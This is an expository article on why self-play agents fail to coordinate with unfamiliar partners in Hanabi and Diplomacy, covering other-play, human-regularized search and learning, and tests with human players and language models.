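The Pokémon agent that treated people as copies of itself improved only inconsistently against them. In a game that depends on cooperation, the same mistake can make an agent fail almost completely. Researchers have studied this in Hanabi, a card game in which all the players are on one team, and Diplomacy, in which seven players compete but need temporary allies.

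### Two signals that work equally well

Suppose two players each press a red or a blue button without talking, and score 1 point if they press the same one. At the start of self-play they press at random and average ½ a point. Once one of them presses red slightly more often than blue, the other scores more by pressing red, and training pushes both towards it. The pair soon scores 1 every time. Another training run is just as likely to end on blue.

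A player from a "red" run and a player from a "blue" run always score 0 together. Separately trained players average ½ across many pairings, no better than before training. Further self-play can't help, because players from the same run already score perfectly together. If a game has ten independent choices of this kind, two runs will agree on all ten only about once in 1,000 times.

Both players pressing red is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both pressing blue. Self-play found an equilibrium each time, but pairing a player from one equilibrium with a player from another doesn't produce an equilibrium.

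### Hanabi scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners

Hanabi players see one another's cards but not their own. The team tries to play cards numbered 1 to 5 in order in each of five colors, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hints to point out every card of one color or number in a partner's hand. The third misplayed card ends the game, usually with a score of 0.

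Hints are scarce, so good players give them extra meanings. A color hint might mean "play your newest card of this color now". Many such codes would work equally well, and partners who train together only need to learn one.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting weights. They then paired each agent with its training partner and with the other agents trained by the same method:

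| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so they don't predict the differences in the last column. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain color to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

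Other-play is a change to self-play that makes such codes useless during training:

1. List the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabeling it that leave the rules unchanged. In Hanabi these are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colors.
2. At the start of each training game, give each player its own random relabeling, so that one may see blue where the other sees red.
3. Train by self-play as usual.

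The agent therefore looks for the policy that maximizes

E<sub>φ</sub>[*J*(π<sub>1</sub>, φ(π<sub>2</sub>))],

where π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> are the two players' policies, φ is a random relabeling and *J* is the expected score. If blue means "discard your first card" to one player, the other may see a green hint, so the code stops working and the agents don't learn it.

Suppose the button game also has a yellow button, which scores 0.9 if both players press it. Ordinary self-play still ends on red or blue, because matching on either scores 1. Other-play swaps red and blue at random during training, so pressing either scores only ½ on average. Every run therefore settles on yellow, and separately trained players score 0.9 together. Without the yellow button, other-play would average no more than ½, because it can't make separately trained players choose the same color between red and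 blue.

Developers have to specify the symmetries for other-play, and some arbitrary codes still work after the relabeling. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used every color hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colors are arranged. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that other-play agents tend to hint the number of a playable card, which the partner often plays without knowing its color.

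Hu and colleagues also asked 20 people from a board game club to play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Teams with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and misplayed three cards in 45% of games. Teams with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and misplayed three cards in 85% of games. (Both averages include points scored before the third misplay.) The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seeds, so a good score with near-copies is weak evidence that an agent can play with people.

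### What human games add in Hanabi

An agent can learn people's conventions directly from records of their games. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 240,000 two-player Hanabi games from the site BoardGameArena, with an average score of 15.88. A clone trained on them, always playing its most probable move, scored 19.72 with a copy of itself.

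An agent trained by reinforcement learning as a best response to this clone scored 23.19 when playing with it. Hu and colleagues suspected that the agent partly exploited flaws in the clone, as best responses to modeled opponents did in poker, and that its moves might confuse a real partner. They therefore built a second agent that trained with a better model of human play, was penalized for moves that people rarely make, and used search during games.

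They recruited 56 testers of mixed ability, who played one game each with a human expert and with the two agents, without knowing which was which:

| Testers | With a human expert | With best response to the clone | With penalized agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

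The standard errors for the whole group are about 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the two agents did about equally well, and their lead over the human experts is uncertain. The experts averaged 23.14 with one another, because they share conventions, but only 9.12 with beginners, so people have trouble with unfamiliar partners too.

In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents. They averaged 22.23 points and reached the maximum score in 32% of games with the penalized agent, compared with 21.21 points and 23% with the best response to the clone. With just over 100 games for each agent, these differences could be due to chance (*p* = 0.097 and 0.058).

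A small collection of human games is less useful. The developers of the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* released 1,858 two-player games and kept about 100,000 private. They tested agents with human-like programs trained on the full collection:

| Training method | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
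| Clone | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Best response to a clone | About 101,000 | 22.59 |

The last agent had an advantage because it learned from the same games as the programs it was paired with. But the best method that used no human games beat every method limited to the small collection.

Off-belief learning builds conventions in stages. The first agent learns to take each hint literally, as if all earlier moves had been random. The next agent assumes that earlier moves came from the first agent, so it can infer a little more from them, and each later agent makes the same assumption about the one before it. Because every run starts from the literal meaning of the hints, arbitrary codes are less likely to develop. The agent that scored 21.04 came from the fourth stage.

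*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures which human conventions such agents miss. For each card played, it compares the chance of a mistake, calculated from the literal hints and the visible cards, with how often mistakes happened. Human players made mistakes 26 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted, and fifth-stage agents 22 points less often.

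Most of the remaining difference came from hints that touch one card but tell the partner to play another. After a color hint of this kind, people beat the literal prediction by 61 points, while the agents beat it by 14. Yet the fifth-stage agent averaged 24.16 points in its own games, compared with 18.52 in the human games. An agent evidently doesn't need every human convention to play Hanabi well, although it may misunderstand a person who relies on one it never learned. The people in this sample came from a community that teaches its conventions, so casual players may use fewer.

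### Newer attempts without human records

Some recent work improves self-play with small changes. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) describes Hanabi agents that are given a larger reward than usual for varying their moves during training, and that always play their most probable move afterward. They set a new record for scores when separately trained agents play together. In another cooperative game, Yokai, the reward apparently had to be so large that the agents no longer coordinated at all.

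The method also gave mixed results in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026). In a card-matching game, agents still did better with their training partners than with separately trained ones, no matter how large the reward was. In a version of Overcooked, the difference disappeared, but only after the reward had made the agents much worse with their own partners.

*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that separately trained copies of its self-play agent cooperate about as well as copies trained together. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), the performance of risk-averse agents dropped less than that of ordinary self-play agents when they changed partners in Hanabi. In both tests, the researchers had trained all the agents themselves. Playing with such partners is easier than playing with people, as Hu and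 colleagues found with a self-play agent in 2020.

Language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing can still fail to agree on a signal. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested them on a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to reveal the animal. Revealing the animal is best if the players have no agreed code, because using the light then scores zero on average.

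In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Each had reasoned that its interpretation was the natural one. Humans probably have no convention for this that the models could have learned. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2 did. When Hayler and colleagues gave the models a shared set of written principles for coordination, the models consistently took the safe 5 points.

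### Diplomacy from scratch

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centers. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. Units are equally strong, so a successful attack usually needs support from another unit, which can belong to a different player. A player with 18 centers wins and scores one point. If nobody gets that far, the players split the point in proportion to the squares of their center counts. Seven equally skilled players would each average 1/7 of a point, or 14.3%.

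In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy without messages, using self-play and no human games. A player can have more than 10<sup>20</sup> combinations of orders in a turn, so DORA considered a short list of candidates, computed an approximate equilibrium among them, and trained its networks to predict the result. It found new candidates by changing the orders of neighboring units in combinations that already looked good.

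In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side. After a correction for luck, its average was 78%. It was still easy to exploit, since an opponent trained specifically to beat it won 90.5% of games.

Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA for the seven-player game and played one copy of an agent against six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, combined search with networks trained on human games. "Human start" is an agent trained much like DORA, but its networks began as clones of human play, and it kept using the clone to suggest candidate orders throughout self-play.

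| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human start | 2.2% |

One DORA agent playing with six SearchBots did slightly worse than average, while one SearchBot playing with six DORA agents achieved almost nothing. Even agents from the two DORA runs did badly when they played together. This is the red and blue problem again, because two allies who attack a third player have to agree on which unit moves and which supports it, and a support order fails if it doesn't match the move exactly.

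### Why the two-player guarantee fails

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent who departs from equilibrium can't hurt a player who keeps to it. To lower the player's result, the opponent would have to raise their own, and at equilibrium no change of strategy does that. If the game is balanced, the player therefore won't lose on average, whoever the opponent is.

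This argument fails with a third player. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara each name one of the others, and any two who name each other each take 1 point from the third. If Ann and Bob name each other, nobody can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium, and Ann gets 1. Bob and Cara naming each other is another equilibrium. If Ann learned the first one and then joins players who learned the second, she names Bob, Bob names Cara, and Ann loses 2. Bob and Cara lose no points by departing from Ann's equilibrium, because the points they gain come from Ann.

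Self-play can still work with more than two players, as it did for Pluribus in six-player poker. But poker players have little opportunity to cooperate, while Diplomacy players can hardly win without doing so.

### Self-play that stays close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a way to keep a strong program close to human conventions. The program first trains a clone τ on human games. It then looks for a policy π that maximizes its expected result minus a penalty for moving away from the clone:

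*u*(π) − λ Σ π(*a*) log[π(*a*)/τ(*a*)].

Here *u*(π) is the expected result, the sum runs over the available moves *a*, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the other players' policies are fixed and move *a* is worth *Q*(*a*), the best policy is

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) e<sup>*Q*(*a*)/λ</sup>.

Suppose the clone plays move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, and the moves are worth 0.20 and 0.25. With a high penalty, λ = 0.1, B's probability rises only to about 15%. With a low penalty, λ = 0.01, it rises to 94%. If B were better by only 0.001, its probability under the low penalty would be about 11%, whereas an agent without a penalty would always play B. The penalized agent therefore stays close to human habits unless another move is much better.

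This also helps it choose between conventions. If people press the red button 60% of the time, red does better than blue with a human-like partner and the penalty also favors red, so self-play that starts from the clone will tend to settle on red.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built this penalty into DORA's training. Their agent, Diplodocus, draws each player's λ at random during self-play, so it learns to play among both typical and stronger-than-human players. In a real game, it uses a very low λ for its own moves but models the other players as staying closer to human play. Diplodocus-High, one of the agent's two versions, trained with higher penalties on average.

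The table compares agents with the same network design, first among a mixture of programs and then among people:

| Agent | Use of human games | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting networks | 15% | – |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting networks, and candidate orders during self-play | 20% | – |
| BRBot | Best response to a clone | 18% | 23% |
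| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty | 28% | 27% |

DORA and DNVI used similar self-play and differed mainly in their starting networks, so they provide nearly the comparison that was missing for AlphaGo Master and Suphx. The warm start raised the score by only about 2 points, and each score had a standard error of 1 point. Self-play seems to have moved DNVI away from human conventions, and its predictions of human moves got worse as training went on. The results among programs may overstate Diplodocus's strength, because five of the eight programs in the mixture used the same kind of penalized search.

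The tournament with people is a fairer test. It had 200 games and 62 human participants, and each game had one agent and six anonymous people. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, Diplodocus-High had the highest Elo rating, Diplodocus-Low came third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd. Diplodocus was well ahead of DORA, but the agents' scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot.

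Three expert players also reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about which version, and one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak" while the other two thought it very strong. They were more consistent in criticizing DORA for starting fights it couldn't win and failing to support potential allies. One expert noted that DORA didn't account for players wanting revenge.

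In the full game, players also negotiate in private messages, which makes human records even harder to replace. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that agents trained from scratch would almost certainly not invent English. Meta's program Cicero learned to negotiate from human games and their messages. It combined a language model with game-theoretic planning and reached human-level play, according to *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026). General-purpose language models now learn English from text other than game records. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) found that even a fairly small one could complete full games without special training, though larger models played better.

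### Do human games hold an agent back?

A penalty for departing from human play might also preserve human weaknesses. Jacob and colleagues tested this by varying the penalty's weight, λ, in a Diplomacy program that used search and played against six clones. At λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it predicted human moves better than search without a penalty and scored about 5% more.

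Those opponents were clones, which favors an agent that models its opponents as human-like. Against a mixture of programs, the mildly penalized agent scored 32.9% and the best agent without a penalty scored 31.3%, with standard errors of 0.7 points. A mild penalty therefore doesn't seem to reduce strength in Diplomacy, but the evidence that it increases strength is weaker.

A heavy penalty can lower a model's score when it plays with a copy of itself. When Hu and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight, λ, from 10 to 1 in their model of human Hanabi players, that score rose from 21.81 to 22.66.

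An agent that departs slightly from a clone can correct some of its weaknesses and also play more like strong humans than the clone does. Jacob and colleagues trained a Go network on professional games, and it predicted 57.8% of professional moves. Adding a search that stayed fairly close to the network raised this to 58.5%, probably because professionals look ahead and the network alone doesn't. When the search could move further from the network, accuracy fell to 57.1%. They found the same rise and fall with the chess clone Maia.

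A low penalty also allows moves that people would hardly ever play. If the clone gives a move a probability of one in a million, the move's value must exceed that of the clone's most likely move by about 0.14 for the two to become equally likely at λ = 0.01, but by only 0.0014 at λ = 0.0001. Diplodocus used the lower λ after the first turn, and one of the experts thought that some of its moves were stronger than any a person would make. It considered at most 30 sets of orders for each player, which may be a more serious restriction because it could miss a good move that its network rated as unlikely, whatever the penalty.
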